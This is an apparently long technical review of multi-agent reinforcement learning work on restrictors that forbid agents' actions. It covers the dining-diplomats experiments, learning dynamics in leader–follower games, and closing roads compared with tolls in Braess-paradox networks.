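| Tiny | 5 | 3 | 243 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 81 |
| Small | 10 | 5 | about 10 million | 1 in 25 | 1 in 2 million |
| Medium | 15 | 7 | about 4.7 trillion | 1 in 49 | 1 in 678 billion |
| Large | 20 | 10 | 10²⁰ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10¹⁹ |

Each run lasted 5 million steps. In that time, random play would produce the global reward about 62,000 times in the tiny game, two or three times in the small one and almost certainly never in the other two. Local rewards would remain common. In the large game, one of the 20 agents would get a local reward every five steps on average.

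Oesterle and colleagues compared three set-ups, with ten runs of each at every size.

| Set-up | Agents' reward | Restrictor's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictor | local | – |
| "Full control" | global | global |
| Restrictor with autonomous agents | local | global |

### Results by size

The measure of success is the share of steps in which all cards matched.

| Size | No restrictor | "Full control" | Restrictor with autonomous agents |
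|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | solved, but not perfectly | almost perfect | almost perfect |
| Small | some success | good | about as good |
| Medium | nothing | about half as good as with autonomous agents | the best of the three |
| Large | nothing | nothing | more than 15–20% of steps in four of ten runs |

Local rewards alone were not enough in the larger games, probably because the diplomats could get stuck. Suppose ten neighbouring diplomats play card 1 and the other ten play card 2. The 16 diplomats inside the two blocks get their local reward. The four at the borders get nothing, but each has one neighbour playing 1 and another playing 2, so switching cards wouldn't help. Since no diplomat can gain by switching alone, the global reward stays at zero.

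The result for the large game is promising but rests on little evidence. Results varied strongly between runs, and Oesterle and colleagues warn against reading the mean as a typical run. Four of the ten runs with the restrictor succeeded and none of the ten without it did, which is a small difference. If the restrictor made no difference, four successes among the 20 runs would all be runs with the restrictor about 4% of the time. Runs with the restrictor also did better in the medium game, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

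### A simple rule solves every size

A restrictor that always allows all agents only the same single card, such as card 1, would get a perfect score at every size. If the restrictor had to choose one card per step and apply that choice to all agents, it would succeed from the first step without learning anything. The task is hard only because the restrictor decides separately for each agent and can allow any combination of cards.

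Leaving agents free to choose therefore can't improve on the best possible rule. With 20 agents, a fixed uniform ban that leaves two cards doesn't even raise worst-equilibrium welfare. If the agents play 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on around the table, each agent sits between two who play different cards, so everyone gets nothing and nobody can gain by switching alone. Only a ban that leaves one card rules out such outcomes.

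Oesterle and colleagues conclude that combining restrictions with the agents' own decisions works better than controlling every action. At most, their results show that this combination is easier to learn in 5 million steps. That could be valuable in a task where nobody knows the best rule, but anyone who understood this game could have written down its best rule.

### Freedom that nobody asked for

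The restrictor's reward did not favour leaving agents a choice, and the restrictor could have allowed only one card at every step. In the small game it sometimes did, but it usually left two or three of the five cards. In the successful runs of the large game, the degree of restriction was around 50%. Oesterle and colleagues interpret this as the restrictor learning that the agents' own decisions are more useful than central control.

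A simpler explanation is that these values reflect the restrictor's starting point. An untrained restrictor forbids about half of the cards, which already leaves two or three out of five and gives a degree of restriction of about 50% in the large game. The restrictor may therefore have learned which cards to forbid, while changing how many would have added little reward.

Once the agents agree on a card, the number of allowed cards no longer affects the global reward. If everyone plays card 3, the reward is the same whether the restrictor allows only card 3 or card 3 and four others. The reward therefore gives PPO no signal to tighten or loosen the restriction.

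The "full control" runs are also evidence against the idea that the restrictor was leaving the agents free to use their local knowledge. Agents in those runs received no local reward, so they had less to contribute, yet Oesterle and colleagues report roughly the same degrees of restriction in both set-ups.

A better test would start the restrictor by allowing every card in some runs and only one in others. If it ended up allowing about half of the cards either way, this would be good evidence that it had learned how much freedom to leave the agents. Oesterle and colleagues mention that a restrictor can start by allowing everything, but theirs started at random.

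They also tried to encourage freedom directly by subtracting a penalty from the restrictor's reward:

r′ = r − α × (degree of restriction),

where r is the global reward and α sets the size of the penalty. This made learning worse, even when they measured success without the penalty. The restrictor dropped nearly all restrictions early in training and only later found more effective ones. In many runs it never earned any reward, even in small games.

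The failure is easy to understand when the global reward is rare. Suppose α is 0.1 in the large game. Forbidding half of the cards incurs a penalty of 0.05 per step and at first earns no reward, while allowing every card incurs no penalty. The single-card rule would still be by far the best, with a reward of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, but the restrictor has to try many penalized restrictions before it discovers this. A designer who wants light restrictions might do better to add the penalty only after the restrictor has learned to coordinate the agents.

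### What "full control" controlled

Oesterle and colleagues say that under "full control" the restrictor prescribes every action, but their results suggest that it didn't have to. If the restrictor had to leave exactly one card, the degree of restriction would always be 86% in the medium game. Instead, it started at about 50% in both set-ups with a restrictor, and in the medium game the "full control" restrictor never settled on allowing only one card.

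The important difference between the two set-ups appears to be the agents' reward. With "full control", the agents got only the global reward, which they would almost never see by chance in the larger games, while the autonomous agents could learn from frequent local rewards. The comparison therefore shows that agents learn better from frequent rewards than from rare ones, but gives little evidence about how much control a restrictor should have. In *GOV-REK*, Rana, Oesterle and Brinkmann (2024) also describe rare rewards as an obstacle for learning agents, which they address by adjusting the agents' rewards during training.

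The "full control" set-up did much better in the medium game than expected from random play. One restrictor network serves all agents, so any bias it has toward a card affects them all. This may make a first accidental match far more likely, though the paper doesn't examine this possibility.

The restrictor could also have received more frequent rewards. If its objective had been the sum of the agents' local rewards, the table with two blocks of ten would have scored 16 out of 20 instead of zero. Oesterle and colleagues gave it only the global reward to represent an operator who knows the goal but not how to reach it. This is a reasonable case to study, but many operators can also measure partial success.

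### Other explanations for the gain

The comparison with no restrictor is cleaner because the agents get the local reward in both cases. The restrictor clearly helped in the medium game and probably helped in the large one. Oesterle and colleagues attribute this to combining the restrictor's view of the whole table with the agents' knowledge of how to coordinate with their neighbours.

Alternatively, the allowed set may work as a message to the agents, because the restrictor chooses it after seeing every card on the table. An agent could learn, for example, that a certain set usually appears when most players are playing card 3. The message might then help even if the agent were free to ignore the restriction.

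Another is that agents learn faster with fewer actions to try. If all agents in the large game had the same five cards, no matter which five, random play would give each of them a local reward once in 25 steps instead of once in 100.

Work outside the Mannheim group shows that restricting agents' actions can greatly affect what they learn. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents in Pommerman, a game in which players blow up obstacles and opponents with bombs. After five days of training, the agents had not won a game, even though their opponents never moved. Agents trained with PPO learned to win when a separate module removed some of the actions available to them.

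Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing What Not to Do*, give a formula for a game much like the dining diplomats. N agents with the same policy each choose 0 or 1 and share one reward. They get r₁ if all choose 1, and lose m × r₂ if only m of them do. If learning starts from a random policy, the probability that it reaches the best one is

p = 1 − (r₂ / (r₁ + N × r₂))^(1/(N − 1)).

With r₁ = r₂ = 1, this is about 36% for five agents and 15% for 20. Forbidding action 0 raises it to 100%. The agents all have the same goal, so the ban helps only because they might otherwise learn the wrong action.

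Fewer actions don't always help, however. *RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes an older method that groups actions by their effects and lets each agent choose from one group at a time. In tests on battles in the video game StarCraft II, most of the method's advantage in the three hardest scenarios disappeared when every group contained all the actions. But random groups were no better than QMIX, an established method that doesn't restrict actions in this way.

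Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with a system that uses GPT-4 to write rules for removing actions. They compared it with random removal in simulations of warehouse stock and traffic lights. The figures show the change relative to the same learning algorithm with no actions removed.

| | Random removal | Rules written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit, 100 products** | +2.1% | +39.1% |
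| **Profit, 500 products** | −0.5% | +29.7% |
| **Traffic delay** | −0.1% | −9.7% |

These rules applied only during training. In the tests, the agents could take any action, so the gain must have come from better learning, not from the rules blocking bad actions.

Random restrictions might work better for the diplomats than they did in these studies. A random group of actions in StarCraft can leave out the attack an agent needs, but the diplomats can agree without any particular card, as long as they have at least one in common.

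The most informative missing comparison is therefore with a random restriction of the same size. At the start of each run, the experimenter would forbid all agents a random half of the cards until the end. The agents would keep their local reward, so only the choice of restriction would differ. If they did as well as with the trained restrictor, having fewer cards would be enough to explain the gain. If they did much worse, the restrictor must have contributed something by responding to the state of the table.

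Other changes to the experiment would test the remaining explanations.

| Change | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Show agents the allowed set without enforcing it | whether the information alone is enough |
| Lift all restrictions after training | whether the agents still need the restrictor |
| Force the restrictor to leave each agent one card | how well real full control works |

### No conflict of interest

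When all the cards match, every diplomat gets the highest possible local reward. The agents may fail to find this outcome, but none has a reason to leave it. In the kitchen, by contrast, either flatmate gains by leaving the mess while the other cleans. Oesterle and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' and the restrictor's goals were "strongly correlated" and leave conflicting goals to future work. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence for the main claim about restrictors, that they can raise total reward even when agents gain individually by departing from the social optimum.

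Oesterle describes a later test that does include such a conflict. Drivers cross a small road network with Braess' paradox, and each takes the route that is currently fastest. With all roads open, they all use the connecting road in the middle, and the average travel time is about 17. The restrictor can close any of the five roads but must leave at least one route open. It learned to close the connecting road during 500,000 steps of training with DQN (Q-learning with a neural network). The drivers then split evenly between the two remaining routes, and the average travel time fell to about 15, the best possible in this network.

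The restrictor thus found a useful ban without being told which road to close. But only 15 combinations of open roads leave a route to the destination, so trying each one would probably have found the answer much sooner. The drivers also followed a fixed rule, so the restrictor was not tested with agents that were learning too.

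## Whether restrictor and agents settle when both keep learning

The road restrictor in the last section learned while drivers followed a fixed rule. If the drivers had also been learning, the same closure could have produced different travel times from one week to the next. The restrictor would then have faced a non-stationary environment, one that changes as the agents' policies change. Oesterle and colleagues expect policies to stay roughly stable in a few domains, such as self-driving cars that must stay close to a certified policy, but not in general.

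The guarantee that Q-learning finds the best policy in a fixed environment requires, among other things, that its adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. Oesterle gives the exact condition. If αₖ is the weight that the k-th update gives to new evidence, the weights must satisfy

Σ αₖ = ∞ and Σ αₖ² < ∞.

The first condition lets the learner correct any early error, however large, and the second makes the effect of random noise shrink to zero. Setting αₖ = 1/k meets both conditions and makes each estimate the average of all samples so far.

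When the agents learn, that average goes out of date, like the counts in the smart home. If a ban yields 2 per step for its first 1,000 steps, while the agents handle it badly, and 4 per step from then on, the average is only 3 after 2,000 steps and takes 20,000 steps in total to reach 3.9. Giving each new result a constant weight reduces the influence of old results faster, but the estimate then keeps fluctuating with chance. Oesterle notes that no known reinforcement learning algorithm converges in every non-stationary environment. Existing guarantees apply only when there are limits on how much the environment changes.

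### When lifting a good ban looks like a success

In the three-action Braess game, learning agents can mislead a restrictor. The table gives the total reward after the agents settle under each of the seven uniform restrictions, counting only pure equilibria.

| Allowed actions | Where the agents settle | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | both play b | 2 |
| a, b | both play b | 2 |
| b, c | both play b | 2 |
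| b | both play b | 2 |
| a, c | one plays a, the other c | 4 |
| a | both play a | 0 |
| c | both play c | 0 |

A restrictor that observed only these totals would need seven trials to find the best rule, but in practice it also observes the steps in between. Suppose the agents have settled on a and c, and the restrictor lifts the ban on b.

1. The agent playing a switches to b, which raises its reward from 2 to 5. The other agent still plays c and now gets 0, so the total rises from 4 to 5.
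2. The other agent finds that b would give it 1 instead of 0, and switches too. The total falls to 2.

A restrictor that updates after the first step records a gain of 1 from lifting the ban, although lifting it lowers the total by 2 in the long run. It also underestimates the benefit of restoring the ban, because both agents then have to give up b, and if each tries a or c at random, the total averages 2, no better than before. Since the restrictor has seen a total of 5 right after lifting the ban and about 2 right after imposing it, it wrongly prefers to allow b.

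### How long each rule has to last

Let k be the number of steps for which only one agent plays b after the ban ends, and m the number of steps the agents need to sort out who plays a and who plays c after it returns. If every rule lasts T steps, and T is longer than both delays, the average totals are

- 2 + 3k/T with the ban lifted
- 4 − 2m/T with the ban in force.

The ban has the higher average only if T is greater than m + 1.5k. When both delays are 100 steps, each rule must be tried for more than 250 steps. A restrictor that ignores the first 100 steps of each trial needs trials only slightly longer than 100 steps, because the totals have settled by then. But it has to estimate the delays, which grow if the agents reduce their learning rates over time.

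Perfect foresight would not help an impatient restrictor. If it discounts later totals by a factor γ per step, lifting the ban for good is worth more to it than keeping the ban whenever

5 − 3γᵏ > 4, or γᵏ < 1/3.

This happens when the second agent takes at least 11 steps to react if γ = 0.9, or at least 110 if γ = 0.99. The restrictor therefore has to change its rules more slowly than the agents adapt, and give weight to results well beyond the time they need to adapt.

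A fast restrictor could exploit the delay by lifting the ban, getting a total of 5, and restoring the ban before the second agent reacts. The agent on b would then go back to a, its best response to c, and the total would return to 4, so the average would stay above 4. This works only while the agents are slow, because once both have learned to play b at the first opportunity, the total drops to 2 every time the ban ends.

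In the dining diplomats' game, Oesterle and colleagues trained the restrictor and the agents together, without slowing the restrictor's learning. Their published procedure trains both after every step. With 20 agents, the restrictor also gathers 20 decisions for every one an agent makes, so it may have learned faster than the agents. The researchers judged the runs long enough for the policies to converge sufficiently, but the results varied widely, so this is uncertain.

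### The slower side leads

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice and one or more followers respond. Here the restrictor leads by choosing a restriction R, and the agents settle on some equilibrium a*(R) of the restricted game. The restrictor looks for the R that maximizes u(a*(R)), where u is its objective. It has to judge each restriction by what the agents would eventually do under it, which in the Braess game means comparing 4 with 2 and ignoring the 5.

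Whether the restrictor leads depends on how fast it updates relative to the agents. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker who keeps updating a prediction model while the people it assesses adapt their data. If the decision-maker updates slowly, people come close to their best response between updates, and the process converges to the best result the decision-maker can get as leader. If the decision-maker updates much faster than people adapt, the roles reverse, and people choose their behaviour based on how the decision-maker will react. The paper mentions ride-share drivers who log off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage, then return once fares have surged.

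The convergence proof for a slow leader assumes that best responses are unique and that the leader's loss, with people's responses included, is a convex function of its choice. Convexity means that the loss has no separate valleys where a learner could get stuck. Even then, the proof guarantees only that the average shortfall per update shrinks with the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates.

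Zrnic and colleagues also prove that the leader doesn't need to wait longer and longer between updates if the followers' learning problem is well behaved and the followers continue from where they left off. If the followers start afresh after every update, their errors keep adding up. A ban can force a fresh start, because agents who were playing the banned action can't continue from it.

Leading is also not always better. In one of the paper's examples, people alter their data to get a higher prediction from a linear model. For one choice of parameters, the decision-maker's loss beyond unavoidable noise is 0.4 when it leads and 0.25 when it follows, and people's gain is also higher when it follows, at 0.5 instead of 0.4. People manipulate less when they lead because they expect the decision-maker to respond to manipulation by making the model rely less on the data. The example involves no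 bans, but it is a reason to treat slow updating as a way to lead and to check separately whether leading raises total reward.

### What the convergence proofs assume

The closest proof for several self-interested agents who all keep learning concerns payments. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) considers a designer who charges each agent per unit of its action and keeps moving the charge toward the harm that an extra unit does to others. Both sides take ever smaller steps, and the designer's shrink faster. If the agents' k-th step has size k^(−0.6) and the designer's has size k^(−0.9), the designer's step is about an eighth the size of the agents' at the thousandth update and about a sixtieth at the millionth. Because the charges look almost constant to the agents as they learn, the agents look to the designer as if they were always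 at equilibrium.

Maheshwari and colleagues prove that this process reaches the social optimum under four main conditions:

- for any charges, the agents have exactly one equilibrium, and it moves without jumps as the charges change
- the total cost is strictly convex
- the agents would settle if the charges stayed fixed
- the designer's updates would converge if the agents were always at equilibrium.

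The third condition can't be dropped. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022) points out that the process cannot converge if the agents keep changing their strategies even when the incentives are fixed. The same is true when the bans are fixed.

Bans often violate the first condition. Forbidding b in the Braess game leaves more than one equilibrium. In the Cournot market, a firm whose rival produces 27 chooses to produce 53 if the forbidden gap runs from 27 to 53, but only 27 if the gap runs from 27 to 55. A restrictor also can't phase in a ban on b, because b is either forbidden or allowed, so it can be slow only by changing its rules rarely.

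Some restrictions would fit the theory better because they can be adjusted gradually. Under any output cap between 27 and 36, both firms produce exactly at the cap, and their joint profit rises steadily as the cap falls to 27. A restrictor could therefore lower the cap a little at a time. In the Braess game, it could forbid b in a share p of the rounds, chosen at random and announced before the agents act. If the agents coordinate whenever b is forbidden, the total reward settles at 2 + 2p, which changes smoothly with p. The existing proof does not cover such restrictors, but extending it to them looks feasible.

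Work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes some of these conditions, usually by adding others. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) allows followers to have several equally good policies, and its algorithm provably reaches a stationary point, where no small change helps the leader but a large one might. In its setting, the leader pays the followers and knows each one's decision problem in advance. Ties between policies are broken in the leader's favour, whereas worst-equilibrium welfare assumes they are broken against it. The followers also don't affect one another, so the result doesn't cover the flatmates, the firms or the Braess game.

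*Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) lets followers affect one another, but assumes that their game is "strongly monotone" for every choice the leader makes. This condition guarantees a single equilibrium, so it excludes the Braess game with b forbidden. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) proves faster convergence for a finite game with one leader, one follower and smoothing terms in both objectives. In that game, errors shrink by a constant factor at each step. The paper also shows that the follower's distance from its best response causes an error in the values the leader learns from. The misleading total of 5 in the Braess game is such an error.

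*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies a leader that starts without knowing its followers, whose types, and hence rewards, vary from round to round. The leader's problem gets harder with more followers because the number of type combinations grows exponentially. Ten followers with two possible types each have 1,024 combinations. The followers respond optimally in every round, so slow adaptation is not a problem in this setting.

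*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) comes closer to the restrictor's task. Its agents may use any "no-regret" method, meaning that in the long run their average reward is at least as high as the best fixed action would have given them. A principal that starts without knowing the agents' rewards can learn them and then steer the agents optimally, but it needs to pay the agents, send them signals and see their full strategies in every round. The principal can adjust a payment until an agent switches actions, which shows how strongly the agent preferred its first choice. A restrictor that can only forbid actions learns less from each trial, because a ban shows only which action the agent takes next.

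Studies of learned mechanism design, in which a program learns to set rules for other agents, do not always test learning on both sides either. In the facility-location test of *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), a learner decides where to build facilities for a population that follows fixed rules rather than learning.

### Three demonstrations with DRAMA

The software from *DRAMA at the PettingZoo* could train the restrictor and the agents at the same time, but none of the three demonstrations in Oesterle's thesis does this with reinforcement learning.

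| | Restrictor | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cournot market** | estimates the market, then restricts once | two firms that adjust their outputs | both profits jump and settle |
| **Navigation** | computes forbidden directions from obstacles | one agent, trained by reinforcement learning | the agent reaches the goal more often |
| **Road network** | trained by reinforcement learning | drivers with a fixed rule | average travel time falls from about 17 to 15 |

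In the Cournot market, the restrictor imposes its only restriction at iteration 40 of about 100. Both firms' profits rise abruptly and then stay at the new level. This is the simplest case of the timescale argument, but it gives little evidence about whether restrictor and agents settle when both keep learning, because the restrictor stops after one decision.

This version of Grams's navigation task has seven randomly placed obstacles that the agent can't sense. Without restrictions, the agent frequently got stuck repeating a blocked move. With projection to the nearest allowed direction, it solved a much larger share of the test maps during 50,000 steps of training, though its routes remained long. The task has only one agent, so there is no conflict of interest to resolve, and the restrictions also compensate for what the agent can't sense.

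Over five training runs on the road network, closing only the middle road became the restrictor's dominant choice. The restrictor appears to have settled, but the drivers weren't learning, so its environment was almost as fixed as single-agent theory assumes.

The dining diplomats' game is therefore the group's only test in which both the restrictor and the agents learned by reinforcement learning, and the diplomats had no conflict of interest.

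### The price of waiting and the price of restriction

Oesterle gives several reasons why learning a restriction policy is hard in general. Forbidding one action may leave the agents' behaviour unchanged or change it completely, so methods that improve a rule in small steps have little to guide them. Agents may look for ways around each new rule, and their behaviour can be chaotic before it settles, and it may never settle. The restrictor therefore gets few useful observations, but real agents would expect acceptable rules from the start.

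Waiting also makes training much longer. If each rule had to last 250 steps, the road restrictor's 500,000 training steps would become 125 million. This favours methods that begin with a model of the agents, as in the Cournot demonstration, or with a short list of plausible rules.

Oesterle also describes a trade-off between the degree of restriction and the gain, from no gain without restrictions to the optimum under full control. The designer has to decide how much restriction a given gain justifies. Oesterle acknowledges that more restriction doesn't always bring more gain. He illustrates the trade-off with a sketch rather than measurements, but there are actual numbers for the Braess game.

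| Rule | Average degree of restriction | Settled total |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0% | 2 |
| b forbidden to one agent | 17% | 5 |
| b forbidden to both agents | 33% | 4 |
| One action each, chosen separately | 67% | up to 5 |
| The same single action for both | 67% | 0 or 2 |

The lightest ban yields as much total reward as full control, although the restricted agent gets nothing. Among uniform restrictions, 33% gives the highest total, and tighter restrictions lower it. If the designer subtracts w times the degree of restriction from the total, forbidding b to both agents is better than no ban when w is below 6. The choice of w is a value judgement that the restrictor can't learn from the agents' behaviour.

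### Agents that play for the next rule

The agents discussed so far respond only to the current rule. Agents who know that a restrictor is learning from them may accept a lower reward now to get a better rule later. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that a follower who knows the leader's rewards can steer a learning leader toward an outcome the follower prefers. The leader correctly learns which choice gives it the most reward given the follower's misleading responses, so convergence alone is not evidence that it has found a good rule.

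In the Cournot market, whether firms have a motive to mislead the restrictor depends on its objective. Suppose it infers the market size from the last round's outputs. If its objective is the firms' joint profit, it will impose the cap that is best for both, and a false signal would only harm them. If its objective includes buyers, it will require each firm to produce at least half the market size (54), which leaves both with no profit.

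One firm can lower the minimum this rule sets by producing 30 instead of 36 in the round the restrictor observes. Its profit in that round falls from 1,296 to 1,260. The restrictor observes a total output of 66, infers a market size of 99 instead of 108, and sets the minimum at 49.5. Each firm then earns about 446 per round instead of nothing.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose delaying the leader's reaction. If an agent's action can't affect the leader's choices for D rounds, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most the agent can gain from misleading the leader is

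γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ),

where γ is now the agent's discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds brings this below 0.01. At γ = 0.99, it takes 917 rounds, so patient agents require a much slower restrictor. The leader can achieve the delay by collecting observations in batches and changing its rule only between them.

A delay reduces deception but does not eliminate it. In the Cournot example with γ = 0.9, cutting output by 6 is no longer profitable if the new rule starts 46 rounds later, but cutting it by 3 still is. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore combine delays with learning methods that still work when agents' responses are slightly worse than optimal.

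Most proofs about learning leaders assume that followers ignore the future, according to *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025). Earlier work had shown that learning can fail against strategic followers in some games. The paper finds that in most games, a leader who starts without information can still learn effectively against a fully informed follower. A designer would need to know whether their own game is one of these.

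Haghtalab and colleagues analyse a single agent, but several agents acting together are harder to deter from deceiving the restrictor. If both firms cut their output to 30 while the restrictor is observing them, each earns 1,440 per round instead of 1,296. They lose no profit by deceiving it, and a longer delay only gives them more rounds at the higher profit. The main obstacle to this cooperation is that each firm could earn still more in any one round by raising its own output.

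## Closing roads compared with charging tolls

Most of the tests so far compared a restrictor with no restrictions. A designer also needs to know whether restrictions work better than payments, the usual way to change what self-interested agents do. In *RAISE the Bar*, Oesterle and colleagues compare the two in road traffic, where the restriction is a closed road and the payment is a toll. They conclude that closures shorten journeys about as much as tolls and treat drivers more equally. The conclusion about journey times is reasonable for the networks they simulated, but the one about equality depends heavily on how they measured it.

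### Why closing a road can shorten every journey

The small network in which a restrictor learned to close the middle road is the road version of Braess' paradox. All drivers travel from junction 0 to junction 3. The delays below reproduce the travel times in the paper, where x is the share of drivers who use a road.

| Road | Travel time |
|---|---|
| 0→1 and 2→3 | 2 + 6x |
| 0→2 and 1→3 | 10 |
| 1→2 (the link) | 1 |

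With every road open, all drivers follow 0→1→2→3, which takes 8 + 1 + 8 = 17. A driver who switched alone to 0→1→3 would need 8 + 10 = 18, so nobody switches. With the link 1→2 closed, the drivers split evenly between 0→1→3 and 0→2→3. The two roads that can get congested then take 5 each, so every journey takes 5 + 10 = 15.

Permanently closing one road is enough to fix the problem in this network. To show why a rule might have to change over time, Oesterle and colleagues add a second group of drivers who travel from a new junction A to a new junction B. These drivers can enter the old network at junction 0 and leave it at junction 2, so they can use the slow road 0→2 as a link. The table gives the travel time when one group makes up all the traffic.

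| Trip | All roads open | Only 1→2 closed | Only 0→2 closed | Both closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 to 3** | 17 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| **A to B** | 25 | 26 | 25 | 24 |

Each group's best closure makes the other group slower than it would be with all roads open. If each group has the roads to itself half of the time, the average travel time is 21 with all roads open and 20.5 under the best permanent rule, which closes only 1→2. An authority that changes the closures with the traffic reduces the average to 19.5, three times the reduction from the permanent rule.

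This is a good argument for adaptive rules, but a weaker one for learned rules. A planner could work out which of the four possible closures is best for each of the two traffic patterns, then switch closures when the pattern changes. Learning is useful when nobody knows which patterns will occur or which closures suit them.

### How much closures can gain

The price of anarchy is the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the lowest total that any routing of the same drivers could achieve. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) shows that this ratio is at most 4/3 when the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic.

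1. At equilibrium, every driver is already on a fastest route. If delays stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, moving everyone to the best routing would not lower the total travel time T.
2. Freezing the delays overstates the true cost of the best routing by a(f − g)g on each road. This is largest when g is half of f, where it equals af²/4, at most a quarter of the road's share of T.
3. So T is at most T* + T/4, where T* is the lowest possible total, and hence T is at most 4T*/3.

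Closing a road can't bring total travel time below that of the best routing, so with linear delays it can cut the total by at most a quarter. The drop from 17 to 15 is about 12%. In Roughgarden's version of the network, where the link takes no time to cross, closing it lowers the travel time from 2 to 1.5, the full quarter.

With other delay functions, the gain can be much larger. Transport models often let delay grow with the fourth power of traffic, which raises the limit on the price of anarchy to about 2.15. If delays can rise arbitrarily steeply, closing roads in a network with n junctions can cut travel time by a factor of up to n/2. With ten junctions, for example, closing four roads can make journeys five times as fast.

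Finding the right roads to close is hard even with linear delays. *Improving Selfish Routing* (2020), lecture slides from the National Technical University of Athens, explains that detecting Braess's paradox is NP-hard, even in networks where the price of anarchy reaches 4/3. Leaving every road open results in at most 4/3 of the delay under the best closure, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better factor. This limit also applies to a learned restrictor, but it concerns the worst case, so the restrictor may still do well on ordinary networks.

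A quicker check can rule out some networks. *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (Fiorenza, Gorla and Salvo, 2026) gives a test for whether a network's layout permits the paradox under some combination of delays and amount of traffic between one start and one destination. For m roads, the method takes on the order of m² steps, and it can update the answer with little extra computation as roads close. Closing a road can remove the possibility of the paradox but never create it. A restrictor could stop searching for roads to close once the paradox is impossible in the remaining network, because no further closure can help.

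How often the paradox occurs is less clear. Fiorenza and colleagues cite a proof that its probability approaches one as random networks grow. Oesterle and colleagues point out that the result depends on a carefully chosen road density and amount of traffic, and they cite evidence that the paradox is less likely when the amount of traffic is random.

### The simulated comparison

Oesterle and colleagues simulated individual cars. At each junction, a car picks the next road on its fastest route, given current delays. Its speed on that road depends on how many cars are there when it enters. When it reaches its destination, it returns to its start, so the number of cars stays constant.

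They compared free traffic, closures and Δ-tolling, an existing method that charges for each road according to its congestion. The method assumes that a road with f cars has the delay

l(f) = a + b(f/c)ᵈ,

where a is the time on an empty road, c is its capacity and d sets how steeply delay rises. At each step t, the toll becomes

τₜ = R × d × (l(f) − l(0)) + (1 − R) × τₜ₋₁.

R lies between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly the toll reacts. If traffic is steady, the toll settles at d × (l(f) − l(0)). Each driver then pays a toll equal to the total delay their car causes for the cars already on the road. For example, if a road's travel time is 2 when empty and 8 in current traffic, and d = 1, the toll settles at 6. At R = 0.1, it rises from 0 to 0.6 after one step and 1.14 after two.

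Drivers differ in their value of money, v, which is 0, 1, 2 or 5 with equal probability. Each driver minimizes travel time plus v times the tolls, so the quarter of drivers with v = 0 ignore tolls.

The first test used a random graph with 59 junctions. Over ten runs, closing one road and charging tolls each cut the average travel time by about 3%. The second test used generalised Braess graphs, which add up to 20 layers to the original network. In each new layer, a slow road from the layer before becomes the harmful link, as in the double network. Over five runs, closures and tolls both helped again, closures by a few percentage points more.

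No restrictor learned the closures in these tests. Oesterle and colleagues knew the best closures for the Braess graphs in advance. For the random graph, they searched for a network and an amount of traffic where closing one road helps, so the 3% gain is not an estimate of what closures would achieve on a typical network. The comparison also favours closures because the researchers already knew which roads to close, while Δ-tolling had to work from current delays. The experiment described earlier, in which a restrictor learned to close the link, included no tolls.

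The tests also don't address the main argument for adaptive rules. Each network had only one start and one destination at a time, so the best closure never had to change and couldn't harm any other group of drivers.

### What the equality result measures

Oesterle and colleagues measured equality by fitting a line relating each driver's travel time to their value of money, v. The table shows the line's slope on the random graph and on two other random graphs from the thesis. A slope of 0.74 means that each extra unit of v goes with 0.74 more steps of travel time.

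| Junctions | Free traffic | Closures | Tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 34 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

On the first graph, where trips take roughly 17 steps, the line implies that drivers with v = 5 take about 3.7 steps longer than drivers with v = 0. This is a real disadvantage if a high value of money mostly reflects a low income.

However, the study's design guaranteed the zeros for closures. Without tolls, a driver's value of money has no effect in the simulation, and the researchers assigned it at random, so any slope other than zero would be noise. The measure can detect unequal treatment by tolls but not by closures, whose effects depend on where people travel. In the double network, closing both roads shortens trips from A to B by one unit of time and lengthens trips from 0 to 3 by one unit, but the measure would still indicate perfect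 equality.

The result for tolls on the Braess graphs is also odd. Drivers with a high value of money had longer journeys on the smaller graphs, as expected, but drivers with a low value of money had longer journeys on the larger ones. The result on the larger graphs can't happen at a true equilibrium, because drivers who ignore tolls take the fastest route and can't be slower than others making the same trip. The cars probably chose roads based on delays that changed before they got there. Oesterle and colleagues say only that the relationship between value of money and journey time varies with the network, and they treat traffic as stable after a few thousand steps.

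Travel time alone also does not fully measure how tolls affect people. A driver who takes a slower road to avoid a toll saves money, and may prefer that trade.

### A toll can go back to the drivers

Oesterle and colleagues also compare total costs, adding the tolls to travel time. By this measure, tolls do much worse than closures on the Braess graphs. They consider this a further argument for restrictions. But a toll only transfers money from drivers to the authority, so if the authority returns the revenue, drivers as a group lose only time.

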